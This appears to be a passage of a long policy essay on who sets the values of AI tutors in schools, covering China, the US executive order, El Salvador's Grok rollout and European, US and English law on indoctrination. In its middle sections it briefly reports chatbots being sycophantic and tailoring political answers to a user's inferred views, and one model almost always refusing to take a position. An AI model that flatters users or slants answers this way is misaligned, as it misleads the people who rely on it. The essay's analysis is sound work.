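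The limit on refusals is the most revealing part. A developer cannot comply by making its model avoid politics, because a model that refuses to answer questions about the political system fails the test. The model has to give acceptable answers to those questions.

The rules for children add controls on access. The 2023 Measures require companies to prevent minors from becoming dependent on their services. The State Council's regulations on protecting minors online, in force since January 2024, encourage content that promotes core socialist values to them. In May 2025 the Ministry of Education issued guidelines that bar primary pupils from using open-ended AI generation on their own, though a teacher may use it in class. The guidelines give older pupils more freedom and limit schools to tools on an approved list. Draft rules for AI companions, published by the internet regulator in December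 2025, would require developers to train them on data that fits core socialist values and to get a guardian's consent before offering minors emotional companionship.

Citizens cannot vote the Communist Party out, so Gutmann's argument gives these rules no authority, however many people in China may approve of them. The rules would breach nonrepression even if an elected government made them. A Chinese AI tutor can freely praise the Anyuan miners' strike of 1922, which the party helped to lead. But if a pupil asked whether miners today should form a union independent of the party, the developer would have good reason to want the tutor to refuse or give the official answer. Officials also control textbooks and the state media. Textbook reform has given economists a way to measure effects on pupils' beliefs, and state media articles end up in the training text of foreign models as well as Chinese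 ones.

### The United States

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It allows federal agencies to buy a large language model only if its developer follows two "Unbiased AI Principles".

The truth-seeking principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The ideological neutrality principle requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate their answers in favour of ideological dogmas. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Much of this resembles what OpenAI and Anthropic already say they want.

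The order's examples are less even-handed. The only dogma it names is diversity, equity and inclusion, and its preamble treats incorporating concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of the problem. A developer could reasonably read the order as warning against slant in one direction. A later president could keep the definition of neutrality and change the example.

The order also says that new contracts must require compliance with the two principles. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke the principles and didn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the vendor pays for taking the system out of service. Agencies are to amend existing contracts where practicable. National security systems can be exempt.

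The White House budget office's guidance, issued on 11 December 2025, relies mainly on disclosure. At a minimum, an agency should obtain the vendor's acceptable use policy, a summary document on the model or its data, instructions for users, and a way for users to report bad answers. For some purchases it can ask for more, such as the system prompt, bias test results, and an account of what the developer did in training. The guidance does not set a pass mark for neutrality. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. That month the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for much of the government, proposed a standard clause that included the two principles.

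The order has little direct effect on schools. States and local districts run nearly all American public schools and buy their own software, and federal law forbids the Department of Education from directing what schools teach. The exceptions are schools that the federal government runs itself, such as those for military families, because the order also applies to models the Defense Department buys. The order is more likely to affect other schools indirectly, since a developer that adjusts its main model to satisfy federal buyers will probably sell the same model to companies that make AI tutors.

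American voters can remove the president, and a successor can revoke an executive order in a day, so this arrangement easily meets Gutmann's first requirement. But Congress did not vote on the order, so one elected official defined neutrality for every agency. Requiring vendors to disclose their instructions does not violate nonrepression and, if anything, helps deliberation. The danger is in how officials apply the word "dogma", and a vendor afraid of losing a contract may drop a legitimate topic before anyone tells it to.

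### El Salvador

El Salvador comes closest to what supporters of government control have in mind, with a national ministry putting AI tutors into ordinary classrooms. On 11 December 2025, xAI and President Nayib Bukele's government announced that they would bring Grok to more than 5,000 public schools and over a million pupils in two years. xAI (2025) promised tutoring that follows the curriculum and adapts to each pupil's pace, and said it would develop the system with the government.

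The following September Bukele published results from a pilot in 171 public schools. A sample of 1,198 pupils had taken PISA for Schools, a test that lets individual schools compare themselves with international averages. Their scores in reading, mathematics and science were about the same as the German and Swedish averages of 2022. Minero (2026) reports in *Nayib Bukele asegura que escuelas con tutores de IA alcanzaron el nivel* that Bukele said the programme had already spread to more than 1,000 schools and would reach every public school within 18 months.

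The dates do not fit well with the common assumption that Grok was responsible for this. A week before the results came out, Musk had posted "Grok providing schooling in El Salvador", and Bukele had replied that there would be great news about it within a week, as Martínez (2026) reported in *Bukele anticipa “noticias fantásticas” sobre Grok en escuelas*. But Minero reports that the pilot had run for a little over a year by September 2026, so it began around the middle of 2025, months before the agreement with xAI. The wider reform started with ten schools in 2024, according to Estrategia & Negocios' *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (2026).

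Grok is also only one of the products involved. El Salvador in English's *How El Salvador Is Using AI Tutors to Transform Public Education* (2026) names three suppliers, Grok, Kira Learning and a company called I Hate Flying Bugs, but does not say which of them supplied the tutors for the pupils who took the test. Kira is certainly working there. Kira's *Welcome Laura Hincapié, General Manager, Latin America* quotes the new manager as looking forward to seeing how the company's platform does in Salvadoran classrooms, but does not name the underlying model. Grok may have joined the pilot partway through, or may power one of the other products. Nobody has shown that the pilot's tutors ran on Grok, so the test scores should not count as evidence about it.

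The PISA for Schools results are weak evidence about AI tutors in general, as Bukele has partly conceded. The 171 schools joined because they had the buildings, internet connections and communities willing to take part, and Bukele acknowledged the resulting selection effect, according to Diario La Página's *Presidente Bukele aclara resultados de PISA for Schools* (2026). He also said the results cannot be credited to the tutors alone, because the pilot included teacher training and other support (Carranza, *Bukele sale al paso de críticas y defiende la reforma educativa*, 2026). A test of reading, mathematics and science also would not measure any change in pupils' civic attitudes.

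On 31 March 2026 the World Bank's board approved a US$501 million loan for a programme that the education ministry will run in grades 2 to 11 until 2031. The bank will pay out the money as the ministry shows progress in learning, in the effective use of technology and in running the school system (World Bank, 2026). Its announcement mentions AI only in general terms and does not name xAI. The whole programme will cost about US$1,065 million, according to *Accelerate Learning in El Salvador with Digital Innovation*, an entry in the Early Warning System's record of development bank projects. Estrategia & Negocios puts the target at about 500,000 pupils, roughly half of xAI's figure, which is another sign that the bank's programme and the Grok agreement overlap but are not the same. The learning targets cover reading and mathematics, so the bank has a financial reason to check those subjects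 but no obvious reason to check history lessons.

It is unclear who approves the tutors' civic content. The education ministry probably has the last word in principle, because it writes the curriculum and sets rules of conduct. El Salvador Info's *El Salvador’s Education Ministry Confirms AI Integration* reported that in late 2025 the education minister, Karla Trigueros, promised to replace "outdated curricula" and distribute six million new textbooks. The Tico Times' *Bukele and Elon Musk Bring Grok AI to El Salvador Public Schools* (2025) describes new requirements on discipline and courtesy and a ban on gender-inclusive language in state schools. But neither partner has named a person or an office that signs off on the tutor's answers. According to a version of the joint announcement in AI Spectrum India's *El Salvador and xAI Launch First Nationwide AI Powered Education System*, the two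 will establish the frameworks for governance, auditing and safety as co-developers, so the company and the government that build the tutor would also write the rules for checking it.

A "curriculum-aligned" AI tutor can still favour either side of a political dispute. Suppose the curriculum tells schools to teach the 1992 peace accords that ended El Salvador's civil war. Bukele has called both the war and the accords a farce, while many Salvadorans regard the accords as the founding of their democracy. If the tutor favoured the president's view, a parent could not tell whether the ministry had asked for that, xAI had guessed what its customer wanted, or the model had picked it up from its training text.

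Bukele won El Salvador's 2024 election by a huge margin, but a popular government can still be hard to remove. In 2021 his allies in the Legislative Assembly replaced the judges of the constitutional chamber, and the new judges allowed the president to run for a second consecutive term, which earlier rulings had forbidden. In July 2025 the Assembly abolished limits on re-election altogether. Dozens of journalists left the country that year, according to the national journalists' association. Dinero's *Assembly approves over US$501 million to modernize education system with technology* reported that the World Bank's loan passed the 60-member Assembly with 56 votes. Gutmann's argument applies to some extent, because the government has an electoral mandate for its school reform, but it applies much less well than it would in a country where an opposition could demand the tutor's instructions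 and a newspaper could safely print them.

### Mill's warning

John Stuart Mill would not have trusted any of these governments to set the values, whether or not voters could remove them. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that a general state education is a device for moulding people to be exactly like one another, in a mould that suits whoever holds power, whether a monarch, a priesthood, an aristocracy or "the majority of the existing generation". To the extent that such an education succeeds, he argued, it establishes "a despotism over the mind".

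Mill wanted the state to make education compulsory and pay the fees of poor children, but not to run most of the schools. He thought it could run some, as one experiment among many competing ones, and check results through public examinations. On disputed subjects such as religion and politics, examiners should ask only about facts, including which writers hold which opinions and on what grounds. A pupil examined this way about a strike would have to know both the strikers' case and the employer's, but could pass while agreeing with either.

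Most democracies ignored this advice and built large systems of state schools, and despotism did not generally follow, perhaps partly because state education was never as efficient as Mill feared. A ministry could issue a syllabus, but thousands of teachers then taught it in their own way, and some of them disliked the government. An AI tutor removes much of that independence. Over a weekend, an official could change the account of the peace accords taught in every class in the country, without having to persuade any teachers.

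Mill's remedy suits AI rather well. A government could set and publish the examination, and let schools choose among several tutors built on different models. El Salvador's use of more than one supplier is a small step in that direction, although this offers little protection if the ministry gives them all the same instructions.

### Applying the European test to an AI tutor

European judges have taken a position between Gutmann's and Mill's. In 1970 Denmark made sex education compulsory in its state primary schools and spread it across ordinary subjects, so that parents could not withdraw their children from it. Three couples objected on religious and moral grounds, citing a clause of the European Convention on Human Rights that requires states to respect parents' "religious and philosophical convictions" in education. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against them on that clause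 by six votes to one in *Kjeldsen, Busk Madsen and Pedersen v. Denmark* (1976).

The judges held that states may plan the curriculum and teach material with religious or philosophical content, even against a parent's wishes, because otherwise parents could object to almost any school subject. But the state must convey this material in an "objective, critical and pluralistic manner", and it must not aim at indoctrination that fails to respect parents' convictions. The Danish law met this standard because it gave children information without urging any particular sexual behaviour on them. The judges also noted that parents could use subsidised private schools or teach their children at home.

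The ban on aiming to indoctrinate is in one respect easier to enforce against an AI tutor than against a teacher. Judges can rarely prove what a teacher was trying to do, but a ministry that wants a tutor to favour one side has to put that in writing somewhere, most likely in the system prompt. An instruction to present the government's labour policy as beyond criticism would be very clear evidence of an aim to indoctrinate.

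The strike lesson is a harder case because nobody intended its slant. One lopsided lesson would probably not breach the Convention, because the court tends to look at a course as a whole. In *Folgerø v. Norway* (2007), it found a violation by nine votes to eight after examining how much weight a compulsory religion course gave to Christianity overall and how hard it was for parents to get a partial exemption. But if the tutor left out the employer's side in every lesson on labour history, the teaching would hardly be pluralistic, whatever anyone had intended.

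A ministry could not avoid responsibility for an AI tutor by blaming its developer. The *Kjeldsen* judges warned that an individual school or teacher might apply a lawful curriculum badly, and said that the authorities must take the utmost care to prevent carelessness, lack of judgment and "misplaced proselytism". The court also held, in *Costello-Roberts v. United Kingdom* (1993), that a state remains responsible for obligations it delegates to private bodies. These rulings suggest that a ministry should test a tutor before buying it and keep sampling its lessons afterwards. Failing to run a trial would count against the ministry under the European rule, whereas a company could use the same failure to avoid the charge of indoctrination under Snook's intention test.

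The test still has gaps. It protects parents' convictions, which the court defines as views with a certain seriousness and coherence, so a father's opinion that the employer was right about the strike would probably not qualify. The clause is in a protocol to the Convention that binds only the Council of Europe members that have ratified it. Switzerland and Monaco have not, and China, the United States and El Salvador are not members. El Salvador has ratified the American Convention on Human Rights, which gives parents a right over their children's religious and moral education but does not mention philosophical convictions. Parents anywhere would also need evidence. The Danish couples could read the statute and the official guidelines before they sued, but a parent complaining about an AI tutor would need its system prompt and a good sample of its conversations with other children.

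## The view that families and users should choose

Supporters of family choice think no single authority, whether a company or a parliament, should determine the outlook of a generation. They want AI systems with different values to compete, and families and adult users to choose among them. A parent who objected to a history lesson could then switch her child to another AI tutor. If she took the ministry to court instead, she might wait years for a ruling, and by then her child would have left the class.

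The best argument for this view is that anyone who sets the values for a whole country will get some of them wrong, and nobody can be sure in advance which ones. If every school uses the same AI tutor and it leaves out the employer's offer of arbitration, a whole year group may grow up without hearing of it. If schools use six different tutors, the omission affects only some pupils, and pupils from different schools might notice it when they compare homework.

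### The American Mind's proposals

The fullest statement of the view is *Parental Rights in the Age of AI Education*, a memo to the Trump administration published on 28 July 2025 in The American Mind, the conservative Claremont Institute's magazine. The memo is openly partisan and presents the danger as coming from the left, partly because well-known models tend to lean left in bias tests. But its main argument would apply equally to a left-wing parent in a right-wing state.

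The memo argues that a government could more easily impose a political directive on a handful of models than on all educators, who can each resist it. It adds that a model that is moderate today may be extreme after its next update, and that a model can change the tone and emphasis of even a neutral textbook passage when restating it.

President Trump had signed the order on "woke AI" five days earlier. The memo warns only about pressure from the left, but its argument gives conservatives a reason to worry about that order too.

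The memo makes three proposals. First, a think tank, watchdog or government agency would put the same questions to every AI model widely used in schools each year and publish the results. One suggested question is how many genders there are. Second, families could choose schools whose AI tools share their values, and developers would be free to build tools with many different worldviews, including religious ones. Third, parents could get copies of their child's chats, inspect whatever the system has stored about the child, and have it deleted. They could also withhold the chats from the school and, in some cases, supply a private model for the child to use.

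The proposal has a practical gap because it relies on families being able to choose a school. Blaze Media's *AI in the classroom is here* reports that MagicSchool, an AI assistant for teachers, already has relationships with the public school systems of Atlanta, Denver, New York City and Seattle. A family there that disliked the product might have to move or pay for a private school. In *School Choice Lets Parents Decide How Much AI Belongs in Education*, the philosopher Chad Engelland accepts this point and argues that such choices should be open to everyone, not just families who can afford private education.

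Advocates of parental rights also disagree among themselves. The law scholar Meg Leta Jones, in *AI is the Latest Threat to Parental Rights in Education*, wants local schools to make the decisions, with parents taking part. The parents' group Moms for Liberty, in its *AI In Education Task Force Meeting Remarks*, asks elected leaders to set standards of "ideological neutrality". A strict neutrality standard would bar public schools from using the religious and right-leaning tutors that the memo hopes for.

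### What American law gives parents

Three Supreme Court cases support parts of this view. All three limit what governments may do, so they are relevant to a tutor that a public school assigns but not to an app that a family buys.

In 1922 Oregon's voters approved a law that would have sent nearly all children aged eight to sixteen to public schools. Two operators of private schools, a Catholic order and a military academy, sued. In *Pierce v. Society of Sisters* (1925), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state has no general power to "standardize its children" by making them accept instruction only from public teachers. The Court also took for granted that a state may inspect all schools and require studies "plainly essential to good citizenship". *Pierce* therefore protects a family that picks a private school because of its AI tutor, but a state could still require that tutor to cover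 the law on strikes.

In 1942 West Virginia ordered all pupils to salute the flag, and schools expelled Jehovah's Witness children who refused. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the order in *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), declaring that no official "can prescribe what shall be orthodox in politics, nationalism, religion". Under the ruling, which did not depend on the families' faith, a school may teach pupils about the salute but may not make them declare a belief. A public school's AI tutor that refused to end a lesson until the pupil typed that a strike was justified would come close to what the Court forbade. *Barnette* probably does not cover an ordinary slanted lesson, because it demands no declaration.

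*Barnette* also gives a practical argument for keeping schools neutral. If public education imposes an ideology, each party and denomination must try to control it or, failing that, weaken it. They would have a very strong reason to fight over a single national tutor. The opinion also warns that small authorities may feel less responsibility to the Constitution and attract less publicity, which counts against Jones's confidence in local schools.

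The most recent case, *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), is about five storybooks with gay and transgender themes that Montgomery County, Maryland, introduced for pupils in kindergarten to fifth grade. The county at first let parents withdraw their children from those lessons, then stopped. The U.S. Supreme Court sided with the objecting parents, six to three. It held that a school burdens parents' religious exercise if it requires instruction that poses "a very real threat of undermining" the beliefs they want to pass on. The Court said judges should consider the child's age, and whether the school presents the material neutrally or in a way that is "hostile" to religious views and presses children to conform. While the case continues, the county must notify these parents before it uses the books, or any similar book, and let their children leave the lesson.

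*Mahmoud* protects only religious beliefs, so it doesn't help a mother who thinks the strike lesson is unfair to employers. Justice Sotomayor argued in dissent that the test has no clear limit. She wrote that the country has more than 370 religious groups, and that schools would have to predict which of them might object to each lesson.

### Opting out of a lesson that nobody has written yet

The majority in *Mahmoud* could judge the lessons in advance because the materials were fixed. The justices quoted the storybooks page by page and the county's written suggestions for answering children's questions. They could ask what would happen if teachers followed those instructions, without needing to know what had happened in any classroom.

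An AI tutor writes its lesson while the pupil is using it. If a nine-year-old working on a fractions problem about a wedding cake asks whether two men can marry, the school cannot warn her parents about the answer in advance, because the tutor hasn't written it yet. It also isn't clear how anyone would decide whether that answer counts as a "similar book".

Parents cannot solve this by trying the tutor at home, because it may answer them differently than it answers their children. In an experiment described in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers gave ChatGPT statements typical of Republican or Democratic voters through its custom instructions and memory, then asked it eight questions on unrelated topics. ChatGPT adjusted its answers to the politics it had inferred. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested models with scripted users who differed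 only in a randomly assigned political identity. GPT consistently adapted to the user's views, while Google's Gemma almost always refused to take a position. A mother whose politics show in her questions could therefore get a reassuring answer that her daughter would not get. The memo's yearly tests would have the same weakness if the testers used only a blank account, but they could ask each question as several different scripted pupils.

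The best substitute for the storybook is probably the tutor's system prompt and the teacher's settings. Like Montgomery County's guidance to teachers, these are fixed texts, and the school could give them to parents before term starts. A prompt telling the tutor to correct any child who doubted same-sex marriage would be strong evidence under *Mahmoud*. But a slant that came from the training text or post-training would not appear in the prompt.

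A school could also put typical questions to the tutor many times and publish how often certain subjects come up. Parents should read these rates with care, because a small chance per answer can become a large one over many questions. If 3% of the answers to ordinary reading questions touch on something a family objects to, and each answer is independent of the others, a child who asks twenty such questions has about a 46% chance (1 − 0.97²⁰) of seeing at least one of those answers.

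Chat records show exactly what the child read, but only afterwards, when it is too late to opt out. They are still more reliable than a six-year-old's account of her day, which the majority in *Mahmoud* thought parents could not realistically depend on. This kind of monitoring has some political support. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence in Education*, the White House asked Congress in a March 2026 framework to "empower parents" to monitor their children's use of AI, though the framework does not deal with education specifically.

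The closest thing to a real opt-out is a setting that makes the tutor decline certain subjects with a particular child and suggest asking at home. Software can apply a different setting to each pupil, which would address much of the dissent's objection about the burden of supervising children who leave the room. For young children, this setting and an open system prompt seem a reasonable replacement for advance notice. For older pupils, the setting would do more harm, because a block on "violence" or "labour politics" could remove half of the strike lesson.

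### Building the choice into the system

Families could also get a choice of values within a single product. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) describes "Overton-pluralistic" systems, which give all the reasonable answers to a question instead of picking one. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable. If a pupil asked whether the strikers were justified, a tutor of this kind would give the strikers' case, the employer's case, and the view that the wage claim was fair but the assaults were not.

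*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out two measures for this kind of system. Coverage is the share of the views people actually hold that the answer includes, and validity is the share of the views in the answer that people hold. If people hold five distinct views of the strike and the tutor presents four views, three of which are among those five, its coverage is 3/5 (60%) and its validity is 3/4 (75%). A tutor could raise its coverage by listing every opinion it can generate, but that would lower its validity.

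A cautious, middle-of-the-road answer does poorly at covering the range of views. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites work by Poole-Dayan and colleagues in which models that covered more views tended to score somewhat lower on political neutrality. Someone also still has to decide which views to include, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that a bad choice leads to false balance, where a fringe claim gets the same treatment as a well-supported one.

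Engineers have built early versions. In one, by Feng and colleagues, a main model summarises the outputs of several smaller ones, each trained on the writing of a different community. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train one small model to give several perspectives by itself.

A steerable system instead answers from whatever viewpoint the user names. This suits an adult who wants to hear a socialist's or a libertarian's account of the strike and knows which one she has asked for. But it can be hard to tell whether the system has adopted that viewpoint. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), a study of how well models follow different organisations' policies, found that in one domain models were about equally accurate even though they reached their decisions in very different ways. Checking only a model's answers could therefore fail to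 show which values it was applying. A family that asked for a Catholic tutor might get the system's usual judgments in Catholic vocabulary. Schools would also have to decide whether the parent, the teacher or the pupil controls the setting.

In *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) propose showing users several AI voices at once. Their mock-up has a Skeptic, an Optimist, a Fact Checker and a Philosopher, which give competing answers for the user to weigh. All four would normally run on one model, which keeps the cost down, but if the model's training left out the arbitration offer, none of them would mention it. Showing answers from different companies' models would help. Ghosh and colleagues also cite an experiment in which several AI agents shifted people's opinions more than a single agent did, so a panel whose members all leaned the same way could be worse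 than one slanted tutor.

Of these designs, showing the range of views seems the best default for a history class. A pupil who has never heard of the employer's case would not know to use a steering control to ask for it.

### The child's own interest

Parents and children can want different things. In *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980), the American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have some rights that adults must hold in trust for them. A six-year-old cannot yet choose a religion or an occupation, but adults can violate her right to choose later by closing off the options now. Parents who educated their daughter entirely with an AI tutor tuned to the family's creed might do this even if they loved her and sincerely believed everything it taught her. Feinberg discussed *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), which let Amish parents take their children out of school after the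 eighth grade. The majority in *Mahmoud* relies on *Yoder*.

The memo's plan for chat records makes the problem worse. A fifteen-year-old from a strict religious home may want to know what atheists believe, but she is less likely to ask if her father can read the conversation. The plan would let her family keep her chats from the school, but the memo doesn't mention keeping them from her family.

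Supporters of choice can reply that a ministry or a company may close off children's options just as firmly, and for far more children at once. They can add that all parents pass on their values, and that a child may still be able to reconsider them. Both replies are fair, but they justify giving parents a large say, not the only one. American law leaves room for this. The Catholic order in *Pierce* claimed that children have a right to influence their parents' choice of school, and *Barnette* protected pupils from being made to profess beliefs. A legislature could let parents choose the tutor while requiring every tutor to explain honestly, when a pupil asks, what other people believe and why. It could also reduce parents' access to their children's chats as the children get older.

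### Choosing to hear what one already thinks

People may pick a system because it agrees with them. In Christian Daily International's *The danger of trusting a chatbot with the right opinions*, Dennis Petri, who directs an institute for religious freedom, describes turning down an invitation to help train a conservative chatbot. Petri shares some of its views but objects to "a machine built to tell you what you already think", whichever side builds it. He would rather have tools that help people find out when they are wrong. Chatbots already tend to agree with whoever is using them, which is known as sycophancy, and choosing a like-minded one would add to the problem.

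One reply is that people already choose their newspapers and churches this way, and that the alternative is to let somebody else choose for them. Another is that many parents will probably choose a tutor for its maths results and price, and accept whatever values come with it. That would make sealed-off political camps less likely, but it would also weaken the hope that a slanted tutor will lose customers to competitors.

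AI systems can also expose people to opposing political views. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) reports that talking to a chatbot that plays a typical supporter of the opposing party reduces hostility between parties. In one experiment, people talked with the chatbot about immigration for five minutes, while a control group debated whether cats or dogs are better. But the researchers assigned people to these conversations and told them to learn how the other side thinks. The families who would gain most from such a chatbot may be the least likely to choose it, so a tutor should probably present opposing arguments by default, even when a family has chosen it for its values.

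### Many brands, few models

Competition protects pupils only if the competitors differ. The memo itself says that most AI education products run on the well-known models, so a family could compare ten tutors and find the same omission in all of them. Choosing tutors built on different models helps less than one might expect, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different companies' models tend to make similar mistakes, including the more accurate models.

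Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, question whether relying on one system is as bad as it sounds. They point out that many different algorithms could be combined into a single system that would do at least as well as the separate ones, and often better. Their examples are decisions such as hiring and lending, where it makes sense to ask which system performs best. But when the question is whether a strike was justified, there may be no correct answer to average towards. Whoever ran the combined system would also be a single target for political pressure, which is the memo's main concern.

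Tutor companies that use the same model can still make their products differ by giving them different instructions and source libraries. If the model's developer lets anyone download it, they can also retrain it, which changes more than instructions do. But a school district that wants real variety has to ask each supplier which model its tutor runs on, and buy from at least two suppliers that use different models.

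## The view that teachers and independent regulators should enforce balance

A school district that buys AI tutors from two suppliers still needs someone to check what both tell its pupils. Some people would give this job to teachers, backed by a regulator that ministers cannot easily overrule. Several democracies have had rules against political indoctrination in schools for decades, and supporters of this view think the same rules should apply to an AI tutor that takes over part of a teacher's work. For example, if a history teacher has to present the employer's side of a strike, an AI tutor teaching the same topic should have to present it too.

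The rules govern how a school handles a disputed question and leave the answer to the pupil, so people who disagree about strikes or immigration can accept the same rules. Teachers and regulators could also divide the work sensibly, since a teacher knows the class and can correct a one-sided lesson the next day, while a regulator can test a product once for thousands of schools, few of which could afford to do it themselves. Britain's broadcasting regulator, Ofcom, already requires television and radio news to show "due impartiality" and can fine stations that don't.

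### Three rules from Beutelsbach

In the 1970s, West German educators were bitterly divided over the purpose of civics lessons. Reinhardt (2016), in *The Beutelsbach Consensus*, recalls that people long suspected civics teachers of quietly spreading one-sided information and judgments. In 1976, the civic education agency of Baden-Württemberg held a conference in Beutelsbach. The participants did not agree on the aims of civics, but the minute-taker, Hans-Georg Wehling, wrote down three principles for teaching it, which he meant as a proposal. Civics teachers across Germany, including the former East, now generally accept them.

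The ban on overwhelming pupils forbids teachers to catch them off guard, "by whatever means", to pass on desirable opinions and so keep them from forming their own judgment. The controversy rule requires teachers to present as controversial whatever is controversial in scholarship and politics. Under the interests rule, pupils should learn to analyse a political situation and their own interests in it, and to look for ways to influence it.

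The phrase "by whatever means" covers software as well as lectures. The controversy rule would also apply to the strike lesson, although nobody intended its slant. Wehling warns that a teacher who loses sight of other points of view, or leaves alternatives undiscussed, is well on the way to indoctrinating the class.

### Writing the rules into a lesson on immigration

Suppose a tutoring company has to turn the three rules into a system prompt for a lesson for fifteen-year-olds on whether the country should admit more immigrants. A first draft might look like this.

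| Rule | Instruction to the tutor |
|---|---|
| Ban on overwhelming | Do not steer the pupil towards any view on how many people to admit. Do not praise or scold an opinion. Do not use one refugee's story, or one crime victim's, as if it settled the matter. |
| Controversy | Treat numbers, selection criteria and deportation as disputed, and give the best case for at least two very different positions. State official figures and current law as facts. |
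| Interests | Help the pupil work out how immigration policy affects her and other people, and what she could do to change it. |

The ban on overwhelming pupils is fairly easy to write, and a teacher reading the conversation afterwards could usually tell whether the tutor had flattered a pupil or played on her feelings.

The controversy instruction takes more work because many claims are neither plain facts nor plain opinions. One example is the claim that immigration lowers wages. In 1980 about 125,000 Cubans arrived in Florida from the port of Mariel, and most of them settled around Miami. The economist David Card found almost no effect on the pay of less-skilled workers there, while George Borjas, studying the same episode, found a large fall for men who had not finished high school. The tutor should teach this as an unresolved dispute among economists. Some answers also differ between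 countries. Immigrants in the United States are less likely than people born there to be in prison, while in Germany foreigners are over-represented among criminal suspects, partly because a larger share of them are young men. A company selling the same lesson in both countries would need two lists of facts and someone to keep them up to date, which a committee of teachers and economists could do.

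The interests rule is the hardest to write. One pupil's parents may be waiting for a decision on their asylum claim, while her classmate's father thinks cheaper foreign labour has cut his wages on building sites. The tutor cannot help either pupil analyse their interests without information about their situation. If it asks for that information, the first pupil may disclose her family's legal status to a company. If it guesses, it will give each pupil the politics it associates with similar people, much as ChatGPT adjusted its answers to the politics it inferred.

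German educators have also changed their minds about what the rule should say. Reinhardt explains that the original wording seemed to license the ruthless pursuit of self-interest, so it has been replaced by a version that adds other people's perspectives and a shared responsibility for society. The draft instruction follows the newer version but does not specify how the tutor should weigh a pupil's own interests against everyone else's. A safer instruction would have the pupil list the groups that a policy affects, think privately about which ones she belongs to, and find out how each could make its views heard. This would protect her privacy, but a good teacher who knew her could do much more.

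Another difficulty is that Reinhardt's advice on classroom debate is harder for an AI tutor to follow than for a teacher. When a class disagrees, the teacher only needs to moderate, or to enforce ground rules if tempers are high. When everyone agrees, the teacher has to bring in the missing views. When nobody cares, the teacher may need to provoke the class, perhaps by arguing a position forcefully and explaining the tactic later. An AI tutor usually talks to one pupil, who cannot supply both sides of an argument, so the tutor would nearly always have to bring in the missing views. Provocation is also riskier for a tutor, because the pupil may log off before the tutor explains the tactic.

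### England's duty of balance

England has put similar rules into law. Section 406 of the *Education Act 1996* requires local authorities, governing bodies and head teachers to forbid "the promotion of partisan political views" in the teaching of any subject. Section 407 requires them to take reasonably practicable steps to ensure that pupils are offered "a balanced presentation of opposing views" when political issues come to their attention at school. The New Law Journal notes that Parliament first passed both provisions in 1986, when Margaret Thatcher was prime minister. Other rules put similar duties on academies and private schools.

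Section 406 is titled "Political indoctrination" but does not define the term. It applies to what the school promotes, so a parent does not have to prove that any pupil has become closed-minded. Section 407 does not require a person to have raised the political issue.

The Department for Education's *Political impartiality in schools* (2022) explains how the government reads these duties. Teachers should be "fair and dispassionate" and, where practical, present at least two significantly different perspectives. They need not give each view equal time or match every view with an opposing one. One of the guidance's examples closely resembles the strike lesson. A teacher finds an online resource on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict that quotes politicians from both sides and has no obvious affiliation. On a closer look, the teacher sees that some quotations are misleadingly shortened and important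 context is missing. The guidance suggests the school may be wise not to use the resource.

The guidance predates classroom chatbots, but its advice on outside speakers fits them quite well. The duties do not bind the speaker's organisation, but schools "remain responsible for what is said to their pupils". They should agree the content beforehand, keep a teacher in the room, follow a one-sided talk with another lesson, and warn other schools about a speaker who broke an agreement. With an AI tutor, the school would approve the system prompt instead of each reply, and chat records could partly replace the teacher in the room. Warning other schools would be more useful than with speakers, because the same product may be giving the same lesson in all of them.

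The law leaves some gaps. A school that breaks the duty may face a complaint or a court case, but the tutor company faces only the penalties in its contract. Section 407 covers pupils at school or in activities the school organises, so it may not apply when a pupil uses the tutor for homework at home. *Problems with Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which teachers spent significant time reviewing and repairing the output of AI tools. A teacher with a full class may well stop checking by half-term, which is a good reason to have a regulator as well.

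### Rules written for AI

England also has product standards for generative AI in schools, first published in January 2025 and expanded on 19 January 2026. The standards, set out in the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), are mainly for suppliers. Under a new section on manipulation, products should not use "manipulative or persuasive strategies", such as flattery, deception, unjustified confidence, pressure to conform, and using guilt or fear to motivate pupils. Products also should not prolong sessions to raise revenue or mix advertising into lessons.

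The standards contain no rule on political balance. Read literally, their ban on persuasive strategies would stop a tutor from arguing for either side on immigration, but the examples given are about getting pupils to keep working, keep using the product or pay for it. At most, the strike lesson could count as "misleading the user". Suppliers are supposed to log prompts and responses, test new versions before release and run a complaints process, which would help anyone checking for slant. The standards also discourage phrases such as "I think", which might make pupils less likely to treat the tutor as a trusted friend with opinions.

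Under one of the standards, a product should reveal answers in stages, starting with hints, and give the full solution only after the pupil has made a genuine attempt. This suits maths better than politics, because on a political question the tutor has to choose which side's arguments to reveal first, and a pupil who gives up early will see only those.

Ministers did not present the new sections as a defence against indoctrination. Chantler-Hicks, in *AI used in schools should detect signs of learner distress*, reports that Bridget Phillipson, then education secretary, wanted "to get ahead of emerging harms" and spoke of mental health and self-harm. Davies (2026), in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, writes that many of the changes reflect what students said in an earlier consultation. Davies also suspects that many tools do not yet meet the standards. The government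 was still developing its rules in November 2026, when Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026) reported new proposals that cover AI tutoring tools. The government could add a duty of balance to the rules, which would take only a sentence or two.

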